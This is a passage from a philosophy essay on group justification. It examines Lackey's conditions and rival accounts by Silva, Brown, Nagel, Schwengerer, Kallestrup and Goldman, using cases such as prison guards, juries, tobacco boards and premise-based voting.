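In the prison version, if a group justifiedly believes whatever most of its members justifiedly believe, it is justified in believing contradictory propositions. Alan, Bart and Chris are the only inmates who could be planning an escape, and for each of them, a different 33 of the 99 guards have good evidence that he alone is planning one. All 99 guards infer that somebody is planning an escape. But 66 of them justifiedly believe that it is not Alan, 66 that it is not Bart, and 66 that it is not Chris. By majority, the group justifiedly believes all three, so it is justified in believing that nobody is planning an escape as well as that somebody is. Lackey calls this the *Group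 Justification Paradox*. Condition 1(b) removes it, because the guards' grounds contradict one another, so the group does not justifiedly believe that somebody is planning an escape.

Silva defends a similar verdict about three detectives who each have strong evidence that a different suspect stole a painting. He argues that their combined evidence doesn't support the claim that anyone stole it, because each detective's evidence suggests that the other two have been misled.

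That does not follow, as the prison example shows with some invented numbers. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that somebody is planning an escape, and Alan, Bart and Chris are equally likely to be the planner. One body of evidence is 20 times as likely to turn up if Alan is the planner as it is if Bart is, if Chris is, or if nobody is. There is equally strong evidence against Bart and against Chris. Any one of these bodies of evidence alone makes it 88 per cent likely that somebody is planning an escape. If the three are independent, together they make it 95 per cent likely. They conflict over who the planner is, but each makes it less likely that nobody is planning an escape.

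If the conflict instead suggested that the guards' informants were inventing stories, the combined evidence might be worth very little. Incoherent bases are therefore a reason to check the evidence, but they don't show that it fails to support the conclusion. A group can have good evidence for a conclusion even if the group accepts none of its members' grounds for believing it.

### Brown on the group's evidence

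Condition 2 makes a group's justification depend on all the evidence its members have between them, and the philosopher Jessica Brown asks why it should. The condition would make sense if a group's evidence included all of its members' evidence, but Brown thinks this view is hard to defend. If one member's evidence includes *p* and another's includes not-*p*, the group's evidence would be contradictory. If Brown has signed a contract to move to another university and told nobody, that fact is part of her evidence but surely not her department's. Many philosophers also hold that something counts as your evidence only if you believe or know it, and a group does not automatically believe or know what one member does. Lackey herself denies that a group knows everything its members know.

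We could instead count only the evidence that most members share, or only what the group itself knows. On either view, a fact that only one guard knows might not be part of the group's evidence, so we would need another explanation of why it defeats the group's justification.

Lackey might say that a group gets its beliefs from its members and so cannot be in a better epistemic position than they are. Brown replies that Lackey's own examples lead her to reject the corresponding principle about testimony, that hearers cannot be in a better position than speakers. In one, a creationist teacher reliably teaches evolutionary theory without believing it, and her pupils come to know it. In another, Millicent sees something clearly but has misleading evidence that her eyesight is unreliable, so she should not trust her eyes. When she tells her friend Bradley what she saw, without mentioning her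 reason for doubt, he gains a justified belief. Brown argues that if hearers can be in a better position than speakers, groups can be in a better position than their members.

She suggests that a group could be justified in believing what its members report even if their combined evidence does not support it. It would be enough that most of the members are reliable, that the group uses their reports reliably, and that the group has no defeater.

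Brown aims this argument at condition 2, but the example of the teacher also challenges condition 1(a), since the pupils learn from someone who does not believe what she teaches. The pay case differs in that no employee tells the group that the sacrifice is right, whereas the teacher states what her pupils come to believe. The group would have to learn the three premises from its members and infer the conclusion, so its justification would also depend on whether that inference is reliable.

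### Silva's alternative

Silva argues directly against condition 1(a). Adapting an example of John Turri's, he imagines jurors who know that the defendant had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Each juror privately concludes that he is guilty on the basis of tea leaves, which indicate that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. No juror's belief is justified, because this is a bad way to reason. But they all recognize that tea leaves have no place in a jury's deliberations, and they argue with one another from the facts alone. Silva thinks that the jury justifiedly believes the defendant guilty although no juror does. One might object that the jurors would come to believe the verdict for the good reasons they discussed, but Silva answers that people can recognize a good argument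 for a conclusion and still go on believing it for a bad reason.

His other example is a corporate board whose members study complicated evidence, come to believe *p*, and tell one another so. Days later, without the evidence in front of them, they all privately suspend judgment, each assuming that the others still believe *p*. They continue to assert *p* and act on it on the board's behalf. According to Silva, the board still justifiedly believes *p*, because its belief results from its earlier response to the evidence.

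Both examples are less extreme than the pay case, because the jurors believe the verdict, though for a bad reason, and the board members once believed *p*. Silva reports that people find a case much less compelling when no member ever believed the proposition.

He also finds condition 2 too demanding. It sets no limit on how long the members would have to deliberate. And because it concerns what *would* happen, a group could lose its justification if one member thought of an ingenious argument against *p* in some nearby possible situation, even if that member was unlikely ever to think of it.

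Silva proposes to replace both conditions with *Evidentialist Responsibilism for Groups*. On this view, a group justifiedly believes *p* on the basis of evidence *E* if and only if:

1. *E* is a sufficient reason to believe *p*, and would remain sufficient if we added any further evidence that enough of the operative members have.
2. The group is epistemically responsible in believing *p* on the basis of *E*. This means that enough operative members carry out the epistemic duties that come with their roles, and that the group properly bases its belief on *E*.

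The theory doesn't explicitly require members to believe *p*, so it might allow a conclusion assembled from different members' findings to be justified. Suppose an inspector establishes the danger, an engineer shows that the guard works, and an accountant shows that the loss of pay is bearable. All three do their jobs well, and nobody has contrary evidence. The only remaining question is whether the group bases its conclusion on what they found.

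Silva describes three ways for a group to base a belief on *E*. Enough operative members may believe *p* on the basis of *E*, they may believe it on the basis of different parts that together make up *E*, or the group may believe *p* now because one of these conditions held earlier. None of these fits specialists who have never considered the conclusion. But Silva allows philosophers who think that group belief consists in joint commitment to replace "believe *p*" with "are jointly committed to *p*". Specialists who agreed in advance to stand by whatever their findings implied could then count as basing the conclusion on those findings. Silva also presents the three ways only as sufficient conditions, so there may be others. His theory can therefore accommodate the specialists' conclusion, but only if combined with a theory of group belief that he does not defend.

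The employees are a harder case because each has some reason to reject one of the conditions. Silva does not settle how many operative members must have a piece of evidence before it counts. If one is enough, any evidence behind A's doubts about the guard, B's about the danger and C's about the pay counts against the conclusion. Whether the group is justified then depends on how strong that evidence is.

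### A packed board and a company that knows

Lackey meant condition 1(a) to stop groups from choosing their evidence, but Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, points out that a group can still choose its members. Directors of Philip Morris who know the dangers of smoking could add so many ignorant colleagues to the board that they themselves became a negligible minority. The newcomers might even have some evidence that smoking is harmless, since in the 1950s the Tobacco Industry Research Committee funded many small independent studies of smoking and heavily publicized the outliers that suited the industry. Nagel worries that on Lackey's account the company might then justifiedly believe that smoking is harmless.

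Condition 2 is supposed to catch such cases, since full disclosure would make the remaining longer-serving directors share what they know. But the company could pick newcomers too sceptical to be persuaded by the truth. Nagel accepts that some interpretations of condition 2, or of justification itself, avoid the problem, but she is unsure which would suit Lackey best. The most promising answer may be that directors of a tobacco company have a duty to find out what the medical research shows, just as the detectives had a duty to keep looking. That duty would deal with the packed board, but the presence of believing members would then contribute nothing to preventing the manipulation. We could impose the same duty on a group that assembles its conclusions.

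Nagel's other challenge is a company that seems to know something that none of its members believes. On the first night of a conference, she looked for a restaurant with Google's browser, used Google Maps to get there, stayed about 90 minutes, and used Google Maps again to return to her hotel. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner, although she is quite sure no employee ever looked at her data. By contrast, if she pays cash for a coffee at Starbucks, she meets one of its operative members, but she would not say that Starbucks knows she was there.

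Nagel thinks Google does more than store information as a filing cabinet does, because its systems also use the information, so that the company treats her differently afterwards. She considers whether algorithms such as those behind Google Maps could count as operative members, and whether Google is a new kind of agent to which our ordinary ideas about belief may not apply. She allows that Lackey's analysis might still fit such companies. But counting algorithms as members would satisfy condition 1(a) only if some algorithm has the belief on its own. If separate programs hold Nagel's search, her route and the length of her stay, there may be no member, human or otherwise, that believes she had dinner there.

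Lackey does not seem to have answered Silva, Brown or Nagel in print. Dunn notes that Lackey's book engages little with objections to the papers it reprints, and no title in the publication list of her CV (Lackey 2025) suggests a reply to any of the three. Lackey could extend her 2014 distinction to Google and say that the company is in a position to know where Nagel ate but does not know, because no employee has looked. But if Google's systems have already used the information to select what to show Nagel, it is hard to see what difference it would make for an employee to look.

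## Accounts on which members need not believe it

On one account, a group's belief can be justified by reasons the members agree to treat as the group's own, even if no member believes the conclusion. The philosophers Frederick Schmitt and Raul Hakli have both used this kind of agreement, called joint acceptance, to explain group justification.

### Jointly accepting a reason

On Schmitt's 1994 account, which Schwengerer quotes in Lackey's wording, a group justifiedly believes *p* if and only if it has a good reason to believe *p* and believes *p* for that reason. A group has a reason if and only if all its members would properly and openly express a willingness to jointly accept that reason as the group's.

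On Hakli's 2011 account, a group is justified in believing *p* if and only if it can successfully defend *p* against reasonable challenges. Its reasons must be collectively acceptable to the group and support *p* according to the epistemic principles of the surrounding community. That community determines which challenges are reasonable and what counts as a successful defence. Hakli regards group beliefs as voluntary acceptances, and someone who chooses to accept a claim should be able to give reasons for it, even though someone who sees a tree may be justified in believing it is there without being able to argue for it.

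Neither account requires any member to believe *p*. Lackey rejects both, but in *When Do Groups Know* (The Philosophers' Magazine) she explains their appeal with the example of a murder trial. Every juror has heard from a reliable source that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has excluded this as hearsay. Supporters of joint acceptance argue that the jury justifiedly believes, on the admissible evidence, that the defendant is innocent, although no juror believes it. They can explain the difference by saying that the jurors accept only the admissible evidence as the jury's evidence.

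### Voters who agree to be bound, and specialists who never meet

Suppose the three employees in the pay case agree, before they vote, that the majority's findings on the danger, the guard and the loss of pay will be the group's reasons for its decision. Employee A thinks the guard would not work, but has agreed to accept the opposite finding as the group's. B and C have done the same for the findings they reject. On Schmitt's account, the group then has reasons to believe that the sacrifice is right, and believes it for those reasons.

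The agreement settles which findings belong to the group, but it does not make them true or well supported. The group has a good reason to think the guard would work if B and C voted for it after reading test results, but not if they guessed. Hakli's account also raises the question of whether the group's reasons are good, because somebody could ask why the group trusts a guard that one of its members thinks is useless. "Two of us thought it would work" might be an adequate defence in a court, where counting votes is an accepted way to settle an issue, but it would hardly satisfy an engineer.

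The agreement also has to last after the vote, because Schmitt requires every member to be willing. A could apparently deprive the group of a reason by backing out once the result is known. The word "properly" in his definition may help, since an employee who has promised to abide by a vote arguably cannot properly withdraw just because of the result.

The account is harder to apply to specialists. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup 2022) adapts an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird. Dr X, a physicist, tries to show that *p*, while Dr Y, a mathematician, tries to prove that if *p* then *q*. They have already written the final step, deriving *q*, and an assistant will publish the paper if and only if both results arrive. They have no further contact, so when the paper comes out neither knows that the team has proved *q*.

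Neither Dr X nor Dr Y has seen the other's result, so it is unclear when they jointly accepted a reason for *q*. Their plan may be enough for joint acceptance. Schwengerer, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, allows that members can jointly authorize one person to make further commitments for them all, as when executives put a finance officer in charge of the company's finances. Similarly, the team could have authorized Dr X to commit it to *p* and Dr Y to commit it to the conditional.

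This would not help if a manager separately hired an inspector, an engineer and an accountant who had never heard of one another, because they would have authorized nobody. Schmitt's definition concerns what members *would* accept, so one could argue that they would accept one another's findings if asked. But a careful engineer might refuse to vouch for a set of accounts. Even if all three were willing, it seems odd to say that they share a reason because of what they would have said if asked.

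### Evidence the group refuses to accept

Schwengerer designed the *anchored joint acceptance account* to answer Lackey's objection that the directors of Philip Morris could refuse to accept the evidence against smoking. He distinguishes *prima facie* justification, which a belief has unless something defeats it, from *ultima facie* justification, which it has once we take everything relevant into account. Joint acceptance by the operative members provides only prima facie justification, and only if the group's ways of forming beliefs are reliable overall. This condition is weak, because a tobacco company that is usually right about crops and wages could meet it even if it based its beliefs about cancer on what was profitable.

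The stronger restriction is that a group's belief can be no more justified than it would be if the group had the evidence it should have. If the evidence the group has accepted justifies a conclusion to degree 0.8, but the evidence it should have would justify it only to degree 0.6, then the group's ultima facie justification for it is 0.6. Evidence that the group should have can therefore lower its justification but never raise it. Schwengerer compares a group that lacks evidence it should have to the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's example of a physicist who avoids every talk and article that might contradict his pet theory. The physicist's evidence supports the theory, but only because he has avoided the rest.

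On this account, a group should have a piece of evidence if the evidence is relevant to the group's social role and easily available to it. Groups partly choose their roles, but the community decides what those roles require. People who regularly play football on a public pitch should know when it is too wet to play without damaging the pitch, and a company that sells cigarettes should know whether they are safe. Evidence is easily available if a significant percentage of the operative members have it or should have it, and what they have is coherent. Directors who read only newspapers that never mention the dangers of smoking still count as members who should have evidence of those dangers.

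Each member's weight is proportional to their responsibility for the subject. In Schwengerer's example, a finance officer has a weight of 0.75 on financial questions, and five other executives have 0.05 each. If the officer and one colleague have seen some figures, together they have a weight of 0.80, even though the other four have not seen them.

Suppose employee A doubts the guard because it failed a test. If A is the company's engineer, the group should have that evidence, which lowers the maximum justification its conclusion can have. If A is a bookkeeper with little weight on technical questions, the evidence may not count as easily available. That seems wrong, because a failed test is equally strong evidence against the guard whoever saw it. Schwengerer partly answers this problem by treating members as easily available sources of information for one another, so a group cannot avoid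 unwelcome evidence by limiting discussion. If the engineer could easily have asked the bookkeeper, the engineer should have known about the test.

Evidence that divides a group evenly is more troublesome. Schwengerer holds that if members' evidence still conflicts after they have fully disclosed it and deliberated, and neither side has a majority, that evidence is not available to the group. The evidence then seems unable to lower the ceiling, yet an unresolved conflict among well-informed people is normally a reason to be less confident.

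Schwengerer admits that supporters of joint acceptance may see his defence as a "pyrrhic victory", since it makes the group's justification depend heavily on what its members know. But unlike Lackey's account, his never treats members' beliefs as a source of justification, so no member has to believe the conclusion. He also accepts that the tobacco company in Lackey's example has no reason to print warning labels. He blames it for lacking a reason it should have had, whereas Lackey would blame it for ignoring a reason it had. On both views, the company's belief that smoking is safe is unjustified.

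Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, makes a similar reply to Lackey's charge that joint acceptance accounts let companies escape accusations of lying. He accepts that Philip Morris would not be lying if it advertised its board's agreed view, and blames it instead for ignoring evidence it has or lacking evidence it should have. This is harder to accept, because every director knows that the advertisements are false, and "epistemic mistake" seems too mild a name for publishing them.

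### Knowledge that no member has

Kallestrup argues, without relying on joint acceptance, that groups can know things their members do not. On this view, some group knowledge is not reducible to members' knowledge, but facts about the members always determine what the group knows. These facts include what the members believe, how they reason and how their roles fit together.

Kallestrup's two examples are the research team and a jury trying a man for careless driving. The police report, CCTV footage and eyewitnesses all indicate that he drove the van that hit the victim. The jurors have also heard from a reliable source that he was at home. The source is wrong, but this hearsay is a defeater for each juror's belief in his guilt, so none of them knows that he is guilty. The judge tells them to ignore the hearsay, and Kallestrup concludes that the jury knows he is guilty. In a civil court,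 where hearsay is normally admissible, a jury of the same people with the same information would not know it.

These jurors do believe that the defendant is guilty, so in this example the jury and its members differ in what they know but not in what they believe. Kallestrup suggests that if the hearsay had made the jurors give up their belief, joint acceptance could explain how the jury still held it.

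Lackey objects that rules against hearsay have no epistemic purpose. Courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the source, even though it may be good evidence. The jury may therefore be legally justified in its verdict without being epistemically justified. Kallestrup replies that a criminal court has no epistemic life outside its legal role, so following the rule is epistemically rational for it. But a rule can be essential to an institution and still lead it to false conclusions. Kallestrup mentions in a footnote that the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Kay Mathiesen have argued that admitting hearsay makes criminal courts less likely to reach the right verdict. This supports a better reply, because if they are correct, the rule does have an epistemic purpose, though this would not justify other restrictions on evidence.

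Lackey also worries that groups could manipulate what they know by changing their standards. For instance, a court might exclude hearsay only from left-handed speakers. Kallestrup answers that a group's standards must fit its purpose and the society around it, and that jurors cannot rewrite the law of evidence.

Lackey could say that the research team is only in a position to know *q*, as the scientific community is when nobody alive has read a published discovery. Kallestrup agrees about the scientific community but thinks the team is different because it has a *dispositional belief*, one that is stored and ready for use. For example, if a car passes while you are deep in conversation, you may believe that a car went by without ever having thought about it. Drs X and Y could easily retrieve *q* together if they got in touch after the proof.

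The comparison is not very close, because the person in conversation has all the information about the car, whereas Dr X and Dr Y each have half of what they need. It seems more important that somebody has already put the halves together, and Kallestrup says that the assistant's deliberate application of the inference is what matters. But an assistant who understands the inference will presumably believe *q*, so the team has a member, or at least a helper, who believes it. For nobody to believe *q*, the assistant must do something more mechanical, such as checking that two envelopes have arrived.

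Kallestrup answers Lackey's argument about group action much as Simion does. Dr X sends off one result because he knows *p*, Dr Y sends off the other because he knows the conditional, and together these actions lead to the paper's publication.

Even if these replies succeed, the worry about Philip Morris remains. A board's decision to disregard the medical evidence is a fact about its members, so a group could manufacture its reasons even if facts about its members determined everything it knew. Kallestrup therefore mentions further restrictions, such as counting joint acceptance only when the members accept a reason in order to reach the truth and avoid error.

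### A grade that no member thinks right

People often agree on a group view for reasons that have little to do with its truth. Mathiesen's example is a committee that gives a student a grade that no member thinks is right. In Schwengerer's similar example, a board jointly accepts that Maggie is the best candidate for a job, although some directors rank her second and the rest third. In *The epistemic features of group belief* (2006), Mathiesen argues that a group's views can aim at truth and be epistemically rational, even if they are not beliefs in the full sense. But she thinks such views are unlikely to be rational on Gilbert's account, which requires only that the members commit themselves to a view as a body.

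A compromise can nevertheless be justified if the members' opinions are good evidence. Suppose two examiners give an essay 70, two give it 50, and they settle on 60. If they chose 60 only to end the meeting, they have no reason to think it is the right mark. But if examiners tend to err in both directions, the average of their marks is a sensible estimate. If the essay deserves 62, the average is wrong by 2, while the individual marks are wrong by 8 or 12. The committee could therefore have a good reason for giving 60 even if every examiner still believes in their original mark. Averaging would not be justified if two examiners gave the essay 70 and two gave it 0 because they thought the student had copied it. The average would be 35, which they can be sure is wrong if the right mark is either 0 or 70.

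Maggie's case can work in a similar way. Suppose each of three directors has a different favourite, and gives that favourite a 50 per cent chance of being the best candidate, Maggie 40 per cent, and the other two candidates 5 per cent each. Averaging their estimates gives Maggie 40 per cent and each of the others 20 per cent. The board would have a good reason to hire Maggie, but not to believe outright that she is the best candidate, because on these figures she probably is not.

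### What the procedure has to do

A premise-based procedure has an advantage over a bare compromise because it supplies reasons along with the conclusion. But on Schmitt's account, the group must believe the conclusion for those reasons. If the employees first made a deal to give up the pay rise and then looked for three conditions that would pass, the votes would have played no part in their decision. They should choose the conditions because they bear on whether the sacrifice is right, preferably before anyone knows how the votes will go. The group must also be willing to drop the conclusion if new evidence overturns one of the findings.

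The employees also need a chance to present contrary evidence before they vote, since on Schwengerer's account the group is answerable for evidence it could easily have had. Hakli would add that the group must be able to explain its findings to people who challenge them. The agreement to be bound should not make this harder. *Group Justification in Science* considers the objection that the joint commitment in such accounts is epistemically unacceptable. One obvious danger is that members who have promised to uphold a conclusion will keep quiet when they learn of evidence against it. They can avoid this by promising to let the conclusion stand as the group's view until somebody produces better evidence.

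A, B and C can do all this while still thinking that the sacrifice is a mistake. The inspector, engineer and accountant whom the manager hired separately may have much better evidence than the employees, and their reports could give the manager an excellent reason to buy the guard. But the three specialists have not agreed to treat anything as a shared reason, so it is doubtful that joint acceptance gives them a justified view as a group.

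## Justification from a reliable social process

The inspector, engineer and accountant whom the manager hired have never agreed to share a reason, but asking them may still be a reliable way to find out whether the company should buy the guard. That could be enough for justification according to *process reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Alvin Goldman proposed this view for individuals in a 1979 article and extended it to groups in 2014.

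### Inference in an individual

Perception and memory mostly give people true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often give them false ones. Goldman thinks this is why we regard beliefs based on sight as justified and hunches as unjustified. He doesn't specify exactly how often a process has to be right, though it must be well over half the time. The believer does not need to know how reliable the process is.

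Even perfect reasoning can lead to a false conclusion if it starts from false premises, so we can ask only that it be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it tends to yield true outputs when its inputs are true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Goldman therefore has two rules. A belief that does not depend on other beliefs is justified if a reliable process produced it. An inferred belief is justified if a conditionally reliable process produced it from justified beliefs. This second rule is recursive, since inferred beliefs can serve as premises for further inferences, but any such chain has to begin with something like perception.

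The premises must also cause the belief. If Arthur justifiedly believes two premises that together imply *p*, but comes to believe *p* only because he wants it to be true, his belief in *p* is unjustified.

Because the theory bases justification on how a belief was formed, a belief can stay justified after the believer has forgotten the evidence. For example, Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in a good newspaper last year and no longer remembers where she learned about them. She is still justified in believing that broccoli is healthy, but she would be much less justified if she had read the same story in an untrustworthy newspaper. The same reasoning could support Silva's claim that the corporate board in his example keeps its justified belief when its members no longer have the evidence in front of them.

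### Goldman and List on consistency and truth

Ten years before he extended his theory to groups, Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, argued that List and Pettit's conditions on group judgment have too little to do with truth. He objected especially to anonymity, because it rules out giving better judges more weight. Suppose a weather bureau has five forecasters who judge independently whether it will rain. Two are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87.7 per cent of the time, so the bureau would do better to rely on one of the two experts alone. It would do best, at 92.7 per cent, if it gave the experts' votes extra weight.

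Goldman's other main example is the FBI before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a simplified version, one field agent knew that a suspect was taking flying lessons, another agent knew the same about a different suspect, and nobody in Washington put the reports together. Everyone's beliefs could still have been consistent. Goldman attributes the failure to the Bureau's system for communicating and pooling information, which a theory of consistent judgment does not naturally cover. He acknowledges that List and Pettit never offered their conditions as a general theory of social epistemology.

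List replied the following year. He grants that consistency alone cannot settle which procedure to use, since many produce consistent judgments. But he denies that rationality and knowledge call for separate approaches. A group faces a "rationality challenge" to keep its judgments consistent and a "knowledge challenge" to get them right. Its success at both depends partly on how it combines its members' judgments. For knowledge, he adapts Robert Nozick's conditions that the group would believe a proposition if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. He measures how well a group meets these conditions by its positive and negative reliability.

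This framework can accommodate the weather bureau. If *r* is the chance that a member is right, the best weight for that member's vote is proportional to log[*r*/(1 − *r*)]. An expert's vote then counts more than five times as much as a weaker forecaster's, so the three weaker forecasters decide the forecast only when the experts disagree.

Goldman also thinks a sound principle would take into account whether a member's vote comes from direct observation, solid evidence or "sheer fantasy". Weights do not fully answer this complaint, because a reliability score measures how often someone is right but not why. Bernhard (2015), in *Can We Know?*, makes a similar objection to List and Pettit's later work, on which a member's judgments can count as reliable even if the member has no justified belief about the matter. For example, an employee who always votes the way a well-informed friend wants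 might have an excellent record without holding any opinion about the guard.

### Goldman's theory of group justification

Goldman's 2014 theory, *social process reliabilism*, deals with this by separating what a group believes from how well justified the belief is. A belief-aggregation process, such as majority voting, determines what the group believes based on what its members believe. Bernhard quotes two principles about justification, which we can call the proportion principle and the process principle.

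- *The proportion principle*: when a group forms a belief in P by aggregating its members' attitudes towards P, the belief is more justified, other things being equal, the more members justifiedly believe P and the fewer justifiedly reject it.
- *The process principle*: a group belief that results from a belief-aggregation process is justified only if, and to the degree that, the process has high conditional reliability.

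Bernhard illustrates the theory with three people who all believe that creationism is false. Mary and Clair are evolutionary biologists, but Rachel belongs to a cult that teaches that humans arrived by spaceship three thousand years ago. Only Mary and Clair are justified in their belief. An individual's inference would fail if it depended on an unjustified belief, but Rachel's unjustified belief only makes the group's belief less justified, because Goldman treats group justification as a matter of degree. If only Mary had good grounds, the group would still be unanimous, but Bernhard would call its belief unjustified.

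The theory applies to what members believe, but groups usually aggregate what members say. Goldman mentions the difference only in a footnote, and Bernhard thinks it deserves more attention because members may vote strategically. In the pay case, each condition passes by two votes to one, so any employee who foresaw the result could prevent it by voting against a condition they believed was met. The procedure would then be aggregating votes that differ from the employees' beliefs. List notes that premise-based procedures are in some respects more open to such manipulation than conclusion-based ones.

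The proportion principle covers only the members' attitudes to P itself. The employees' group did not reach its conclusion by aggregating attitudes to that conclusion, so the principle gives it no justification. If we applied the principle anyway, the conclusion would do as badly as possible, since nobody believes it and all three employees may be justified in rejecting it. Nobody believes the specialists' conclusion either, but it would do slightly better because nobody rejects it. The process principle is not limited to attitudes to P, but it mainly states a requirement, without specifying which of the members' attitudes should count.

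### Applying the theory to premises

We can naturally extend the theory by applying the proportion principle to each premise separately, and then applying Goldman's rule for inferred beliefs to the group. If the group justifiedly believes the premises and derives the conclusion from them by a conditionally reliable process, it is justified in believing the conclusion. In the pay case that process is deduction, which never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

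Suppose each employee has good grounds for all three of their answers, even though some of the answers are wrong. Then, for each premise, two employees justifiedly believe it and one justifiedly rejects it. The proportion principle only makes comparisons, so it does not determine whether two out of three is enough. If it is enough, the group is justified in believing a conclusion that no member believes.

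The specialists have the opposite problem. Only the engineer has a view on the guard, so only a third of the group justifiedly believes that it would work, although nobody disputes it. The group should not count as less justified because the accountant has no opinion on an engineering question. For distributed procedures, the principle should count only the members assigned to a premise.

Conditional reliability also needs a new definition for majority voting, because A and B disagree about the guard and so the inputs to the vote cannot all be true. It is not enough for most inputs to be true, since even a good procedure can then reach a false conclusion. If all three employees correctly judge that the danger is serious and that the guard is effective, but two wrongly judge that the loss of pay is bearable, seven of their nine judgments are true and the group's conclusion is still false.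 The procedure guarantees a true conclusion only if most of the judgments on *each* premise are true.

Goldman explains how the members' justification becomes the group's by following Sanford Goldberg, who argues that a belief-forming process can extend from one person to another. If a witness sees something under conditions slightly too poor to justify a belief, a friend who accepts the witness's report is not justified either, even if the friend has done nothing wrong. Similarly, a careless test by the engineer could leave the group unjustified in its conclusion even if everyone else made no mistakes.

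Goldberg had testimony in mind, but Goldman thinks a group forming a belief is more like one person reasoning. He holds that hearers of testimony need the speakers' reasons as well as their word, which would be impractical in a large group. He also finds it unclear who the hearer would be, since a group can hear only through its members. Bernhard replies that one member could collect the reports, that members have to communicate on either model, and that not everyone accepts Goldman's view of testimony. She adds that his model treats the members' beliefs as part of the group's mind from the start, whereas for List and Pettit the aggregation procedure turns individual attitudes into group ones.

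For assembled conclusions, it seems best to use each model for a different stage. If the employees' beliefs were already the group's premises, the group would be reasoning from both "the guard works" and "the guard does not work". It is more natural to say that the group receives conflicting reports about the guard, accepts the majority's report, and then reasons from its own three findings.

### Who or what draws the conclusion

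Arthur's case shows that the group must reach its conclusion because of the premises. Suppose employee C counts the votes and announces the result. C thinks the loss of pay would be unbearable, so C cannot infer from his or her own beliefs that the sacrifice is right. C can infer that the group is committed to that conclusion, but this is a belief about the group, whereas the group's conclusion is about the danger, the guard and the pay. C can still draw the conclusion on the group's behalf, because that is C's job and C would announce a different conclusion if the votes changed.

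A chair with more discretion could break this connection. If she had already decided to buy the guard and would have announced the sacrifice regardless of how the employees voted, her announcement would resemble Arthur's wishful thinking. If she announced the result only when she agreed with it, the group's reliability would depend partly on her judgment. The group might then be more reliable, but it would no longer follow a pure premise-based procedure.

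In the FBI case, Goldman says that at least one official with the right authority had to receive the field agents' messages, believe them and pool them. He regards the Bureau as a hierarchical group, whose beliefs are roughly those of the officials in control of the matter. An official who had pooled the messages would presumably have believed the result, so at least one member would have believed the Bureau's conclusion. A company that lets votes on an argument's premises settle its view does not need such an official.

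A spreadsheet that displays "buy" when all three conditions pass would connect the conclusion to the votes more reliably than C or the chair would. A reliabilist has little reason to object that the spreadsheet understands nothing, since people's own inferences depend on brain processes they do not supervise. But Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection to the idea that reliability is enough for justification. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that such a power is possible. When it suddenly makes him believe that the President is in New York, his belief does not seem justified. A company that inherited the spreadsheet and obeyed it without knowing what it calculated would be in a similar position. The employees have a better justification because they know why the three conditions settle the question.

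Somebody also has to watch for defeaters. If the engineer found a fault in the test of the guard, the spreadsheet would keep displaying "buy" unless somebody reopened the vote. The group can therefore leave the derivation to a machine as long as some members understand the rule and can stop the machine, even if they don't believe what it displays.

### Long arguments

Goldman's rule for inferred beliefs sets no limit on the number of premises. If a group is justified in believing each of a hundred premises, the rule implies that the group is justified in believing they are all true, even though each added premise is another chance for error. Similarly, a careful historian who is justified in believing each claim in a long book would be justified in believing that the book contains no mistakes. This is particularly awkward for conclusions that no member believes, because groups are more likely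 to reach them when there are many premises.

A reliabilist can point out that the historian has this problem without belonging to a group, but that is no reason to trust a committee that reasons from a hundred premises. Goldman's view that group justification comes in degrees doesn't help much either. We expect the conclusion to be less justified than the premises, but the process principle doesn't explain why, since deduction is perfectly reliable however many premises it has.

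A better test would assess the whole process, from the members' first contact with the evidence to the group's conclusion, and count the conclusion as justified only if that process is reliable. This fits the original reason for caring about reliability, which was to reach true beliefs. It means giving up the simple rule, so a group could have good grounds for every premise, reason correctly, and still not be justified in its conclusion. That is uncomfortable for a court or committee that has promised to stand by what its findings imply, but it seems less bad than certifying the historian's book as free of errors.

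### Describing the process

Whether a process is reliable depends on how we describe it. If Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside, he has used perception, vision, and the visual recognition of maple trees in sunlight. These may differ in reliability, and the theory needs to specify which one matters. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*.

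Suppose the employees' company has used premise-based voting a hundred times and reached a true conclusion in 90 of them. In ten cases every member rejected the conclusion, and only four of those conclusions were true. The process behind the pay decision is right 90 per cent of the time if it is "premise-based voting at this company". If it is "premise-based voting at this company when nobody believes the result", it is right only 40 per cent of the time, and the group is not justified.

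The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to the generality problem that draw on psychology. They would exclude descriptions such as "perception while wearing green socks", because socks play no part in producing the belief. Jack Lyons describes a process by the procedures that causally contribute to the belief and the variables that affect how they work. If we apply his proposal to groups, we should apparently ignore the employees' opinions of the conclusion, since they don't influence a premise-based result. James Beebe instead keeps narrowing the description until no further distinction makes a statistical difference to reliability. On his proposal we should consider the employees' opinions, because the company's record is much worse when nobody believes the conclusion. So two replies of the same general kind lead to opposite verdicts on the pay case.

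Another approach is to describe the process as ordinary people would. In an experiment by Martin Jönsson, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions tended to choose the same verbs for how the characters had reached them. Asked how the company reached its view, most people would probably say "they voted". But "they voted" also describes the conclusion-based procedure, which would have given the opposite answer.

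Goldman's more recent reply is that we can often recognize a reliable process without being able to describe it exactly. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots and can tell that her technique is reliable. This could work for an expert panel that answers many similar questions and later learns the truth. It is less useful for a company that votes on one safety device, or for a committee whose membership changes every year, since it is unclear whether the committee's earlier successes still count. Where there is a long record, it seems sensible to use the narrowest description that still covers enough cases to estimate reliability. If the company's record included those ten cases, it would be hard to justify leaving them out.

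### Votes and degrees of confidence

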